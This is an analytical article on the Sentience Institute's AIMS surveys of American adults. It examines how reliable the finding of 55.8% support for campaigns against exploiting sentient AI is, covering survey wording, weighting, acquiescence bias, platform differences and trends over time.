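# US public support for campaigns against exploiting sentient AI: the Sentience Institute's AIMS surveys

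## The survey and the question it asks

Since 2021 the Sentience Institute, a US research nonprofit, has asked samples of American adults whether they agree with the statement "I support campaigns against the exploitation of sentient robots/AIs." In 2023, 55.8% of those with an opinion agreed. The statement ("the campaigns question") is one of several dozen in the institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Other questions cover how threatening Americans find AI, what mental capacities they think it has and what they expect of it in the future.

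In AIMS, a sentient AI is one that can have good and bad experiences. There is no agreed test for whether any existing system qualifies, and Americans are split on whether one ever could. Pauketat (2022), in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, reported that 34.82% of the first sample thought AI sentience possible, 23.65% thought it impossible and 41.53% were not sure. About two thirds of that sample therefore gave their views on campaigns for beings they thought impossible or were not sure could exist.

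### Who runs it, and when

Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak, Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis designed the 2021 survey. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis have run the main survey since then.

The institute favours wider moral concern for AI, as it does for animals. In *2025 End of Year Summary*, Pauketat (2026) wrote that "the future well-being of all sentient beings" depends on the norms people adopt now. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) discussed research that could "lay the groundwork for advocacy for sentient AIs in the future". Their idea for the group of questions that includes the campaigns question came from the institute's earlier measure of opposition to animal farming. The institute also draws lessons for industry from its results. In a Sentience Institute press release on the 2023 wave, Pauketat said that the public wanted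 more safety and caution than AI companies were showing.

To the researchers' credit, they recorded predictions for 77 results before collecting the 2021 data. Each prediction was a range, and they expected 80% of the ranges to contain the actual result. 53 of them (69%) did. Of the other 24, 18 were too low and six were too high.

AIMS has two parts, a main survey and a one-time supplement. The main survey includes the campaigns question and repeats largely the same questions in each wave (round of data collection). The supplement has different questions and a separate sample.

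| Round | When | Adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Main survey 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 |
| Main survey 2023 | April–May 2023 | 1,169 |
| Supplement 2023 | May–July 2023 | 1,099 |
| Main survey 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 |
| Main survey and supplement 2025 | 2025 | not yet reported |

The 2023 supplement and the 2024 survey are easy to confuse because both samples happen to number 1,099. The supplement covered AI safety, regulation and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The 2024 figure includes only respondents recruited through the polling company Ipsos and its partner panels. For comparison, the Sentience Institute also put the 2024 questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a cheaper recruitment platform.

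Each wave uses a fresh sample, so the surveys can compare groups of Americans from 2021 to 2024 but can't track how one person's views changed. The method is at least consistent, since Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, kept the 2021 procedure and changed only the codes that respondents typed in for two forecasts.

As of early December 2026, the latest wave with published results is from 2024. The institute does not appear to have published any results from the 2025 wave or announced a wave for 2026. This may mean little, because *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reported the answers from late 2024 only in February 2026.

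### From a panel to a percentage

Ipsos recruits respondents from online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. It uses its own iSay panel and others, including Dynata and Disqo. It fills quotas for age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income until the sample roughly resembles the adult population on all six. In 2021 the quotas for some income and education groups were hard to fill, so the team raised its limit on the number of respondents.

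Researchers call a sample like this nationally representative, and it nearly is on those six traits. But quotas don't make it a random sample of the whole country. Even if a survey includes the right number of people over 55, those who join survey panels may think differently from those who never would. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* describes Ipsos as a quota-based platform and warns that different online samples may have further biases of unknown size.

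Respondents complete the questionnaire on their own devices. Questions on the moral consideration of AI, including the campaigns question, come near the start, either just before or just after a block on AI's place in society. The order of these two blocks is random, as is the order of questions within each, so no single neighbouring question influences everyone's answer. The neighbouring questions do share a slant, however, because the campaigns question is one of twelve statements about practical measures, such as legal rights for sentient AI or a ban on using it for labour without its consent, and agreeing with any of the twelve means supporting the measure.

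The researchers define three terms on screen. "Robots/AIs" are intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, now or in the future. The examples given are robots, problem-solving computer programs and virtual copies of human brains. "Sentience" is the ability to have good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering, and "sentient robots/AIs" are those with this ability. The first definition is so broad that one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of an uploaded human mind, and respondents in 2021 showed different levels of moral concern for different kinds of AI.

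The survey does not define "exploitation" or "campaigns". Pauketat and colleagues explain that they left some words undefined because people already share a common meaning for them, more definitions would have made the survey more demanding, and they did not want to impose their own concepts. They concede that some respondents may have misunderstood terms such as "welfare" and "moral circle" (the set of beings whose interests a person thinks matter), and the same could be true of "exploitation" and "campaigns". Exploitation might mean unpaid work, cruelty, or any commercial use of a being that can suffer, and the word already implies blame. A campaign could be a petition or a push for a new law. The percentage who agreed may therefore include people who had different things in mind.

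Respondents choose one of six answers to each statement: strongly disagree, disagree, somewhat disagree, somewhat agree, agree or strongly agree. The scale has no midpoint, so anyone who leans neither way must pick a side or choose the separate "no opinion" option. The researchers included that option partly for people who think AI could never be sentient and who might find the statements irrelevant.

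The team then weights the responses, counting some respondents a little more and others a little less so that the sample matches census figures. It uses a method called raking, in which a program adjusts the weights to fit one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all six traits fit at once. The targets come from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau.

The more unequal the weights, the less precise the survey's estimates. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision. In 2021, the 1,232 respondents had an effective sample size of 942. Recruitment evidently went better afterwards, because the effective sample size was 1,109 for 1,169 respondents in 2023 and 1,023 for 1,099 respondents in 2024. The 2023 sample was therefore more precise than the 2021 sample, although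 it was smaller.

These sizes give the margin of error. For a share *p* and an effective sample of *n*, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.558 and *n* = 1,109, the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. But the 55.8% excludes everyone who chose "no opinion", so the true *n* is lower. If around 18% of the sample chose that option, about 906 effective respondents remain and the margin grows to 3.2 points. Support among people with an opinion is therefore somewhere between 52% and 59%, a majority but not a large one. The formula assumes a random sample, so the margin covers only random sampling error. It does not include any bias from who joins online panels or how people interpret the word "exploitation".

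The team preregistered each of the waves it has reported, filing its plans in a public archive, the Open Science Framework. It filed the 2021 hypotheses, predictions and method in October of that year, then amended the plans in December, during data collection, to allow for a change in sampling. Preregistration makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the answers, but it doesn't prevent researchers from wording a question to get a flattering result. The open data are more useful for that. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, a data release by Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, contains the answers, and the survey materials and analysis code are also public, so anyone who distrusts the institute's interpretation of the campaigns question can analyse the responses themselves.

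### Two ways of scoring the same answers

The 55.8% is an agreement rate. The researchers exclude everyone who chose "no opinion", then calculate the share of the remaining respondents who answered "somewhat agree", "agree" or "strongly agree", counting all three answers equally.

The 55.8% support figure excludes respondents with no opinion. Suppose the "no opinion" rate on the campaigns question in 2023 was 18.29%, the 2021 average for the nine questions in its group. Then supporters would have made up 55.8% of the remaining 81.71%, or 45.6% of the whole sample. Out of every hundred Americans surveyed, about 46 would have supported such campaigns, 36 would have opposed them and 18 would have taken no position. Supporters would still have been a majority of those with an opinion, but not of all respondents.

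The result depends on a borrowed "no opinion" rate. Total support drops below half if more than 10.4% of respondents choose "no opinion". Pauketat gives the 2021 rates for four single statements: 16.86% for a ban on developing AI sentience, 14.49% for legal rights for sentient AI, 11.87% for the claim that AI welfare is among the most important social issues, and 9.50% for the claim that AI may harm future generations. Any of the first three rates would put support for campaigns between 46% and 49% of all respondents. The fourth would leave it just over half, but that statement is about danger to humans, on which people seem readier to take a view. Support is therefore most likely a little under half of all adults. The campaigns question's own rate can be computed from the open data and should replace the assumed one wherever the exact figure matters.

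For their statistical analyses, the researchers score the same answers differently, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree", with "no opinion" at 4, between "somewhat disagree" (3) and "somewhat agree" (5). Each person's score on the Pro-AS (artificial sentience) Activism index is their average across nine questions about protecting sentient AI and speaking up for it. A person who agrees with the campaigns question (6), somewhat disagrees with legal rights (3) and has no opinion on the other seven (4 each) scores 37 divided by 9, or about 4.1.

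Pauketat and colleagues keep the "no opinion" answers because dropping them would shrink the sample and could bias the results if people without an opinion differ from the rest. The concern about bias is a good one, and it also applies to the agreement rate, which excludes those people. But scoring "no opinion" as the midpoint is also a guess. It treats people who have never thought about sentient AI, and perhaps those who find the idea absurd, as halfway between support and opposition.

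The group average can also change while the agreement rate stays the same, because only the average includes people with no opinion. If 80 out of 100 people in one wave have an opinion and average 5, and the other 20 have none and count as 4, the group average is 4.8. If 30 people have no opinion in the next wave and the other 70 still average 5, the group average falls to 4.7.

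## How many people support such campaigns, and what the support rests on

The campaigns question ranks in the middle of the survey's statements about protecting sentient AI by level of agreement. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 agreement rates, which exclude people with no opinion. In the 2023 supplement, a separate sample responded to ten of the same statements with the word "sentient" removed. The table gives both versions.

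| Statement | Sentient AIs | All AIs | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 76.4% | 60.7% | 15.7 (11.6 to 19.9) |
| They deserve respect | 71.1% | 55.7% | 15.4 (11.1 to 19.7) |
| Support safeguards on scientific research | 65.2% | not asked | |
| Physically damaging them without consent is wrong | 65.1% | 46.2% | 18.9 (14.5 to 23.3) |
| Support welfare standards | 57.5% | 42.9% | 14.6 (10.2 to 19.0) |
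| **Support campaigns against their exploitation** | **55.8%** | **53.0%** | **2.8 (−1.8 to 7.3)** |
| Support funding for protective research | 52.0% | 41.8% | 9.8 (5.8 to 14.7) |
| Ban medical experiments without consent | 49.2% | not asked | |
| Ban labour without consent | 47.9% | not asked | |
| Reprogramming them without consent is wrong | 45.2% | 29.7% | 15.5 (11.2 to 19.8) |
| They belong in the moral circle | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 (4.0 to 12.7) |
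| Support legal rights | 37.7% | 26.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 14.9) |
| Would consider joining a demonstration | 35.6% | 29.3% | 6.3 (2.1 to 10.5) |

Most respondents object to cruelty. Fewer agree with statements that involve legal rights, a place in the moral circle or their own time. Levels of support for campaigns, welfare standards and protective research are too close to rank with much confidence.

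The supplement, which asked about a more concrete case, also found less support for stronger obligations. Asked about a large language model that developed the capacity to suffer, 67.9% agreed that people must not cause it unnecessary suffering, 56.9% that they must pay more attention to its welfare, and 50.4% that they must respect its personhood. An earlier study by Lima and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues discuss, found a similar pattern. Its participants tended to reject most of 11 proposed rights for AI, such as free speech and the right to enter contracts, but not protection from cruel treatment.

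### From approving to joining

While 55.8% supported campaigns against exploitation, only 35.6% would consider joining a demonstration against mistreatment. If everyone who would consider demonstrating also supports the campaigns, they make up roughly 64% of supporters. Fewer would probably attend, because considering a demonstration is not a commitment to go.

Supporters who wouldn't demonstrate may still be sincere, since demonstrating takes time and many people who back a cause never march for it. The survey has no matching question about demonstrating for animals or the environment, so it can't show whether 35.6% is low for a cause of this kind. Pauketat and colleagues saw the same contrast in 2021, and noted that people were more willing to have governments and companies fund protective research, which requires nothing directly from respondents.

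Signing a petition takes less effort than marching. Anthis and colleagues cite an experiment in which Spence and colleagues showed 167 undergraduates a video of a human or a robot asking them to sign a petition for robot rights. Of the students, 46% said they would sign, and it made no difference who asked. That share is between the two AIMS figures, although students are a poor match for a national sample.

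In the supplement, 29.8% of respondents agreed that AI welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world today, while 72.4% agreed with a similar statement about AI safety.

### Labour and subservience

Support for a ban on using sentient AIs for labour without their consent was 47.9%, about eight points below support for the campaigns, even though unpaid work is perhaps the most obvious form of exploitation. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that 80.06% agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. If that view was as common in 2023, at least 36% of people with opinions both supported campaigns against exploitation and wanted AIs to be subservient (55.8 + 80.1 − 100).

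These views can be consistent. The subservience statement covers all robots and AIs, so a person can want today's software to obey and still want protection for a machine that suffers. Others may accept sentient AIs as servants and object only to cruel treatment, much as people do with working dogs. There is some evidence that people can endorse subservience and still be concerned about how AIs are treated. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) found no clear relationship in the 2023 supplement between endorsing subservience and a cluster of attitudes that included this concern. Many supporters of a campaign against exploitation may therefore object to how people treat AIs, not to AIs working for people.

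Pauketat and colleagues suggest that wording could also explain the weaker support for the labour ban, because people may not think "consent" applies to AIs. This can't be the whole explanation, since 65.1% agreed with the statement on physical damage, which also mentions consent.

### What the word "sentient" adds

If concern for AI depends on its capacity to suffer, removing the word "sentient" should reduce support. Without the word, agreement was 18.9 points lower on the physical damage question but only 2.8 points lower on the campaigns question, the smallest gap among the ten questions.

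A gap that small could be chance. Suppose about 900 effective respondents in each survey had an opinion, which is close to the estimate for the main survey. The margin of error for the difference between the two shares is then

1.96 × √(0.558 × 0.442 / 900 + 0.530 × 0.470 / 900) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. Subtracting this from 2.8 gives −1.8 and adding it gives 7.4, almost exactly the published interval. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with the word making no difference. They are also compatible with a gap of seven points.

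The campaigns gap seems to be smaller than the gaps for torture, respect, physical damage, welfare standards and reprogramming, since its interval ends below theirs. It is also the smallest overall, but that may be luck, because its interval overlaps with those for the other four statements, including the one about joining a demonstration.

The researchers did not randomly assign the two wordings within one sample, so the comparison is not an experiment. The surrounding questions also differed. Pauketat and colleagues explain that the main survey has a clear moral framing, while the supplement is framed around risk and safety, and its questions about the moral treatment of AIs come after those on risk. Each gap therefore combines the effect of changing one word with the effects of the other differences between the surveys.

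The different framing may have exaggerated the gaps. Respondents in the supplement who saw more risk from AI tended to show less moral concern for it. If thinking about risk reduces concern, the supplement's agreement rates are lower than they would have been in the main survey. In that case, the word "sentient" might not increase support for campaigns.

Mentioning sentience may matter so little here because "exploitation" already implies a victim, so respondents picture an AI that can suffer either way. This is only one conjecture, and the result for "torturing" weighs against it. That word implies a victim at least as strongly, but the gap there is 15.7 points.

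Some respondents may instead have thought of people misusing AI, for instance to commit fraud, which would be an easy misreading in a survey that opened with AI risks. It would also explain why more people supported campaigns against exploiting AIs (53.0%) than thought it wrong to damage them physically without consent (46.2%) when the questions left out the word "sentient". The order reverses when the word is included. Misreading seems the most plausible of the explanations, and if it is right, part of the 53.0%, and perhaps part of the 55.8%, reflects concern for humans.

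Endorsing a campaign also commits people to nothing. This could raise agreement with both versions, but it doesn't explain the small gap between them, because saying that AIs deserve respect commits people to no more, and that gap is 15.4 points. Support also differs between campaigns that are equally easy to endorse. In the supplement, 71.3% supported public campaigns to slow down AI development, 15.5 points more than supported campaigns against exploiting sentient AI in the main survey. Almost the same share, 71.0%, supported government regulation to slow development, which suggests that people were reacting to the aim and paid little attention to the means.

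### Would people agree with anything?

Agreement always counts as support for protection, so the results could be inflated by acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that respondents may have given the answer they thought morally respectable. Anthis and colleagues add that respondents may infer from a whole survey on sentient AI that its creators take the issue seriously.

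The 2021 report's main reply is that people also agreed with less flattering statements, such as that AIs are threatening or should be subservient. This is a fair answer to the worry that respondents gave answers that sounded respectable, but it does little to rule out acquiescence, because someone who agrees with everything would agree with those statements too. The spread of answers in the table is better evidence against acquiescence, since only 35.6% would consider demonstrating, and so no more than about a third of respondents can have agreed with every statement.

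Anthis and colleagues also tested two reversed questions in the supplement, both about slowing AI development. One asked about a six-month pause. In the original version, which gave the arguments for a pause, 69.1% supported it. In a version written from the critics' point of view, 65.9% did. This suggests that one-sided arguments had little effect on support, but acquiescence could still have inflated both figures, since both versions asked whether people supported the pause.

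In the other, more useful reversal, 71.0% agreed that they supported regulation to slow AI development, while 36.7% of people shown the opposite statement agreed that they opposed it. Those shares total 107.7%, when they should total about 100%. If acquiescence (the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content) raises agreement with both statements equally, it adds about 3.9 points to each, and true support is about 67%.

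The same correction would reduce support for campaigns against exploitation from 55.8% to about 52%, and the margin of error would extend below 50%. This estimate is rough, because people may be quicker to agree with statements about sentient AI, which most of them have thought about less. A bias of six points would remove the majority. The main survey has no statement opposing such campaigns, so nobody can measure the bias directly.

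The Sentience Institute made a similar omission in its earlier survey on animal farming, where it chose not to reverse many statements, to avoid confusing people. It conceded that this might have been the wrong decision. According to the statistics site Our World in Data, that survey's data now include the statement "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses".

### The slaughterhouse precedent

The animal farming survey that inspired the Pro-AS Activism index gives reason for caution about agreement with strong statements. In 2017, 47% of American adults with an opinion agreed with "I support a ban on slaughterhouses", although only about 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian. In the same survey, 97% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice.

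Researchers got similar results when they repeated the question. The institute found 44.8% support in 2020 and 49.1% in 2021. Norwood and Murray, who thought the original figure outrageous, also got a similar result in 2018. But they then asked the people who had agreed whether they had known that they would not be able to eat meat without slaughterhouses. Of these people, 27.1% said they had not. Not counting them as supporters lowered support from 47% to 34%.

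Support was much lower in Rethink Priorities' 2022 study, *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. Its researchers described a proposed law banning slaughterhouses, defined the term and gave an argument for each side. In a first survey, 20.4% of one group of 350 people supported the ban, compared with 7.9% of a second group of 350 who were also asked to explain their answer. The intervals were wide (11.0% to 34.7% and 4.3% to 14.0%), so the effect of asking for reasons is uncertain. A larger survey of 2,698 people, all asked for reasons, found 15.7% in support and 67.7% opposed. Excluding "don't know" answers, as AIMS does with "no opinion", raises the 15.7% only to 19%.

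Rethink Priorities explains the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of replication. Repeating a procedure can show that it gives the same result, but only a different procedure can show whether the result means what people think it means. Every wave of the main AIMS survey words the campaigns question the same way, so comparing waves can't show whether the answers mean what people think they mean.

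The questions around a statement seem to affect answers less than its wording does. *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* (Britton and Norwood, 2022) describes an experiment with a representative online sample of Americans, which tested whether a question that brings out people's ideals affects their later answers. It sometimes did, and people also tended to repeat similar answers out of habit, but both effects were small. By contrast, in an unofficial count of 1,528 respondents, which the economists had not checked, 26% agreed with the plain statement about banning slaughterhouses, and 18% agreed when it continued "and will stop eating meat". Among those with an opinion, agreement fell from 42% to 24%.

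Support isn't always low when a survey question gives arguments on both sides. The institute's animal survey also had a question that gave reasons for and against banning all animal farming, and the average answer in 2021 was 4.12 on a six-point scale, slightly in favor of a ban. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its results may depend on the arguments it chose.

Support for campaigns seems unlikely to fall as steeply as support for banning slaughterhouses did. Supporting a campaign is milder than supporting a ban, and it doesn't threaten anything respondents eat or use every day. But people know far more about meat than about sentient AI, and many still seem not to have considered what a slaughterhouse ban would mean. A fairer test would be to tell respondents what a campaign demanded, such as an end to unpaid work by sentient AI assistants, and what users would have to give up. Only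 55.8% are in favour under the current wording, so even a modest fall would leave supporters in the minority.

### Who agrees more

The best evidence on who supports such measures comes from regressions on the 2021 data, which estimate how strongly each trait predicts an answer with the others held constant. Pauketat and colleagues single out a vegan diet and exposure to AI narratives as predictors of moral consideration for AI. They measured moral consideration with six indices, including Pro-AS Activism. The link with diet fits their finding that people who care more about animals tend to care more about sentient AI. But well under 2% of Americans are vegan, so vegans account for very little of the 55.8%.

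Exposure to AI narratives could matter more because it is much more common. It predicted five of the six indices, while owning a robotic or AI device predicted none. Despite its name, the measure averages how often people read or watch material about AI, from science fiction to news and research papers, with how often they interact with AI that responds to them. The regressions can't show whether the stories make people concerned or attract people who already are.

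Age and gender were also consistent predictors, though the summary of the 2021 results doesn't give a direction for either. A separate question from 2023 suggests younger people may be more sympathetic. Anthis and colleagues found that 25.6% of adults aged 18 to 35 thought some existing AI was sentient, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 or older, though people who think an AI is sentient don't necessarily want a campaign on its behalf.

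Moral consideration was also higher among people who thought artificial beings could have spirits, who more readily attributed human qualities to technology, or who showed less prejudice against beings not made of biological material.

All of these patterns describe indices, not the campaigns question. A group can score higher on Pro-AS Activism because it supports legal rights or research safeguards more strongly, even if it is no more likely than other groups to support campaigns against exploitation.

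## Whether support has changed since 2021

Support for campaigns against exploiting sentient AI probably didn't change much between 2021 and 2023, but the surveys could have missed a shift of several points. Anthis and colleagues compared the two waves and found no statistically significant change in responses to any question about protecting sentient AI, including the one about campaigns.

The agreement rate for the campaigns question was 55.8% in 2023. The Sentience Institute gives the 2021 and 2024 rates in interactive tables and data files, not in the text of its reports, so the comparisons below leave them out. There appears to be no published statistical test of the change from 2023 to 2024. In their 2024 analysis, Pauketat and colleagues tested for differences between two recruitment platforms, not between years, and advised caution about the trends.

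### How large a change the tests could detect

In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 questions and indices across the first two waves and found that nine changed significantly. Even if opinion had stayed the same, 93 tests at the usual 5% level would produce four or five significant results by chance. The team therefore applied a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

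The correction works with p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if opinion hadn't changed. In the usual version, researchers rank the results from the smallest p-value to the largest, then look for the last one whose p-value is no higher than

0.05 × *k* / 93,

where *k* is its rank. That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. Since only nine passed, the other 84 must all have had p-values above 0.05 × 10 / 93, or about 0.005. A change could therefore be significant in an ordinary test, where the threshold is 0.05, and still fail this one.

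This means the test could miss real changes in answers to the campaigns question. Assuming again that about 18% had no opinion, the effective samples were about 770 respondents in 2021 and 906 in 2023. The agreement rate would have had to change by about 6.8 percentage points to be significant on the corrected test, or by 4.8 points on an uncorrected one. A fall from 60% to 55.8% would not have been significant on either test, nor would a rise from 52% to 55.8%. A test on average scores could be somewhat more sensitive, but "no significant change" is still weak evidence that support stayed the same.

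Related survey questions give some idea of whether support has risen or fallen. The table combines the 2021 rates from Pauketat and colleagues with the 2023 rates from Anthis and colleagues.

| Statement | 2021 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% | 71.1% | −3.8 |
| Physically damaging them without consent is wrong | 67.8% | 65.1% | −2.7 |
| Support welfare standards | 59.0% | 57.5% | −1.5 |
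| **Support campaigns against their exploitation** | in data files | **55.8%** | |
| They belong in the moral circle | 48.3% | 44.6% | −3.7 |
| Support legal rights | 37.2% | 37.7% | +0.5 |
| AIs may harm future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% | +5.5 |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 57.7% | 61.5% | +3.8 |

Agreement fell on four of the five other protection questions, but each fall is smaller than its margin of error of four to five points. Four falls are not necessarily more convincing than one, because the same people answered all the questions, and a 2023 sample that happened to be slightly less sympathetic would have lowered all four. Support for legal rights, perhaps the most demanding of the five protections, hardly changed.

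### What did change

Americans became more worried about AI between 2021 and 2023. The share who thought it might harm future generations rose by 5.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.1 points. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and people in 2023 also reported reading, watching and using more AI-related material. They attributed more mental capacity to existing AIs, especially analytical thinking, and thought AI was more likely to become sentient within 100 years.

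Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 57.7% in 2021 to 61.5% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. If about 17% of respondents had no opinion each time, as in 2021, the changes and their margins of error are as follows.

| Period | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | +3.8 | ±4.7 |
| 2023 to 2024 | +4.5 | ±4.5 |
| 2021 to 2024 | +8.3 | ±4.7 |

Neither step is conclusive, but the rise over all three years is too large to put down to sampling luck.

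A Sentience Institute summary lists the rise in support for such bans from 2021 to 2023 as significant, while the 2023 report describes it as a change in raw scores that did not pass the corrected test. Both can be right if a test on average scores gave a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05, because the rise would then be significant by itself but not as one of 93 comparisons. Such a test can find a change that the agreement rates don't show, because it also counts moves from "agree" to "strongly agree".

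Analyses also disagree about changes in moral concern for particular kinds of AI, such as companion robots and personal assistants. The 2023 report names a significant increase only for animal-like companion robots. Concern for others, including language algorithms, rose only in the raw scores. Anthis and colleagues used different tests and corrections on the same two waves and found a broader increase. Pauketat later wrote that moral concern for AI welfare had "significantly increased". The disagreement is mostly about how strict a threshold to use. Neither analysis found a significant change on the campaigns question.

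Belief that AI could ever be sentient barely changed between 2021 and 2024, despite rapid progress in AI. In the unweighted 2024 figures, 35% of respondents thought it possible, 25% thought it impossible and 40% were unsure, all within two percentage points of the 2021 results.

What people imagine when they read the questions may have changed more. Pauketat and colleagues asked directly about sentient AIs because they thought the meaning of hypothetical questions might vary with social context and over time. But someone who pictured a household robot in 2021 may well have pictured a chatbot in 2023. If people feel differently about the two, agreement could shift, or stay level, for reasons unrelated to their views on exploitation.

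### How changing the sample could create a false trend

Respondents in the 2024 Ipsos and Prolific samples gave significantly different answers to 82% of the questions. Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific respondents scored 0.25 points lower on the Pro-AS Activism index (95% interval 0.13 to 0.37), which is equivalent to one in four people answering one step lower on every question in the index.

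Both groups' unweighted averages were below the neutral score of 4, at 3.81 for Ipsos and 3.58 for Prolific. They were below neutral despite the 55.8% majority for campaigns in a different year partly because the index also includes less popular measures, such as legal rights and joining a demonstration. But even a single question can have majority agreement and an average below 4, because the agreement rate doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

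Take an invented group of 100 people:

| Answer | Score | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 7 | 4 |
| Agree | 6 | 12 |
| Somewhat agree | 5 | 30 |
| No opinion | 4 | 18 |
| Somewhat disagree | 3 | 10 |
| Disagree | 2 | 10 |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 16 |

Of the 82 with an opinion, 46 agree, for an agreement rate of 56%. The average score is 3.88 because most supporters agree only mildly, while many opponents disagree more strongly. An average below 4 on the index is therefore consistent with a majority supporting campaigns, but it is a reason not to assume that the majority feels strongly.

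Differences between respondents do not easily explain the gap between the platforms. Prolific respondents were more liberal and less religious, and 64% of them had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of Ipsos respondents. Pauketat and colleagues calculated how much of the gap such differences could account for, and got −110.6% for Pro-AS Activism. The figure is negative because, based on their traits, Prolific respondents should have scored about 0.25 points higher than Ipsos respondents (1.106 × the unweighted gap of 0.23). They scored 0.23 points lower, so something the researchers did not measure accounts for nearly half a point.

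One possible explanation is acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. The Ipsos sample agreed more than the Prolific sample that AI is threatening, that governments should ban sentient AI and that sentient AI deserves protection, as one would expect if Ipsos respondents were readier to agree. They also gave higher ratings on scales that don't involve agreement, such as how much emotion current AIs can experience. A general habit of choosing higher answers could explain those ratings too, but so could a real difference in opinion. If this habit explains the differences, the 2023 figure of 55.8% is probably too high, because that sample also came from Ipsos and its partner panels.

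A change of survey platform between waves could look like a change of opinion. In 2024, 57% of Prolific respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of Ipsos respondents. Had the institute used only Prolific that year, the series would have run 57.7%, 61.5%, 57%, and readers would have concluded that support rose after ChatGPT and then faded. Researchers have a practical reason to switch, since Ipsos costs an estimated 40–50% more and takes about twice as long, according to a reply under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the report by Pauketat and colleagues. The same problem arises when anyone compares the AIMS figure with another company's poll, even if the wording is identical.

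The team also weighted each Ipsos wave to census estimates for a different year, using 2017 for the 2021 wave, 2021 for the 2023 wave and 2023 for the 2024 wave. The make-up of the adult population changes slowly, so this should matter far less than a change of platform.

### Does fear of AI reduce support for protecting it?

Support for protecting sentient AI did not rise in the years after ChatGPT's release, although exposure to AI narratives did. In 2021, people with more exposure tended to show more moral consideration for AI, so support might have been expected to rise too. Exposure may not have caused that concern, or it may have caused it while something else cancelled the effect.

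Pauketat and colleagues suspect that fear may be involved. They hypothesize that attention to the risks of AI now may reduce moral consideration for AIs later. They worry that people may come to treat AIs as they now treat farmed animals, accepting that they can suffer but not giving them legal protection.

They have some evidence for this. Perceived threat rose between 2021 and 2023 while practical support for sentient AI drifted down. In the 2023 supplement, perceived risk was also linked to lower moral concern. In the 2021 data, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who were more cautious about developing sentient AI expected its welfare to be a less important social issue in the future and saw less need for future advocacy.

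The drift is the weakest of these findings. It wasn't statistically significant, and with only two survey waves, anything that rose will appear linked to anything that fell. The 2021 correlations are also mixed. Caution didn't correlate with moral consideration for sentient AI in the present, but it did correlate with lower expectations for the future, which aren't necessarily what respondents wanted.

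Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. Fear may make people less sympathetic to AIs, but people who already sympathise with AIs may also find them less frightening, and a general liking for technology could produce both sympathy and lower fear. The surveys also cannot show whether the individuals who became more afraid also became less concerned, because each wave questions different people.

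The platform comparison doesn't fit a simple trade-off either. Prolific respondents felt less threatened by AI than Ipsos respondents, by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, but they were less willing to protect it, the opposite of what a trade-off would predict. There could still be a real trade-off if Ipsos respondents choose higher answers to everything, because that would raise both their fear and support scores and could hide the effect.

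People support a ban on sentient AI for different reasons, so rising support for one is not good evidence of falling sympathy. Some fear such systems, while others don't want to create beings that could suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's call for a moratorium on artificial consciousness, which partly inspired the AIMS questions on caution, is based on the second concern. Someone with that concern can consistently support both a ban and campaigns against exploitation.

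An experiment would provide stronger evidence than another wave of correlations, and AIMS may already contain a small one. The survey randomizes the order of its first two blocks, so about half the respondents consider whether AI might harm them, their country and future generations just before they reach the statement about campaigns. If thinking about danger reduces support, that half should agree less often. Anyone can check this if the data files record the order. Pooling the three published waves would give a margin of error of about four points, which is enough to detect a sizeable effect but could miss a smaller one. Three statements about harm are also a weak prompt for fear compared with years of news coverage.

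## What the results imply for AI welfare policy

### What the researchers recommend

In their 2021 report, Pauketat and colleagues were cautiously hopeful about advocacy for sentient AI. They wrote that people's willingness to give such AI some moral consideration might mean that advocacy will be tractable, or that respondents had misunderstood the questions. They thought advocates might make more progress on rules for scientific research than on legal change. They also suggested that, in the near term, trying to ban the creation of sentient AI might achieve more than working on labour standards.

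The 2021 figures give little support to that last suggestion. The researchers compared support for a ban on developing sentient AI (57.7%) with the lower support for a ban on using it for labour without its consent. But a labour ban is much stricter than a labour standard. The closest survey item to a labour standard is the statement on welfare standards, and 59.0% agreed with it, slightly more than the share who supported the development ban. On this comparison, public opinion gives no reason to prefer the ban.

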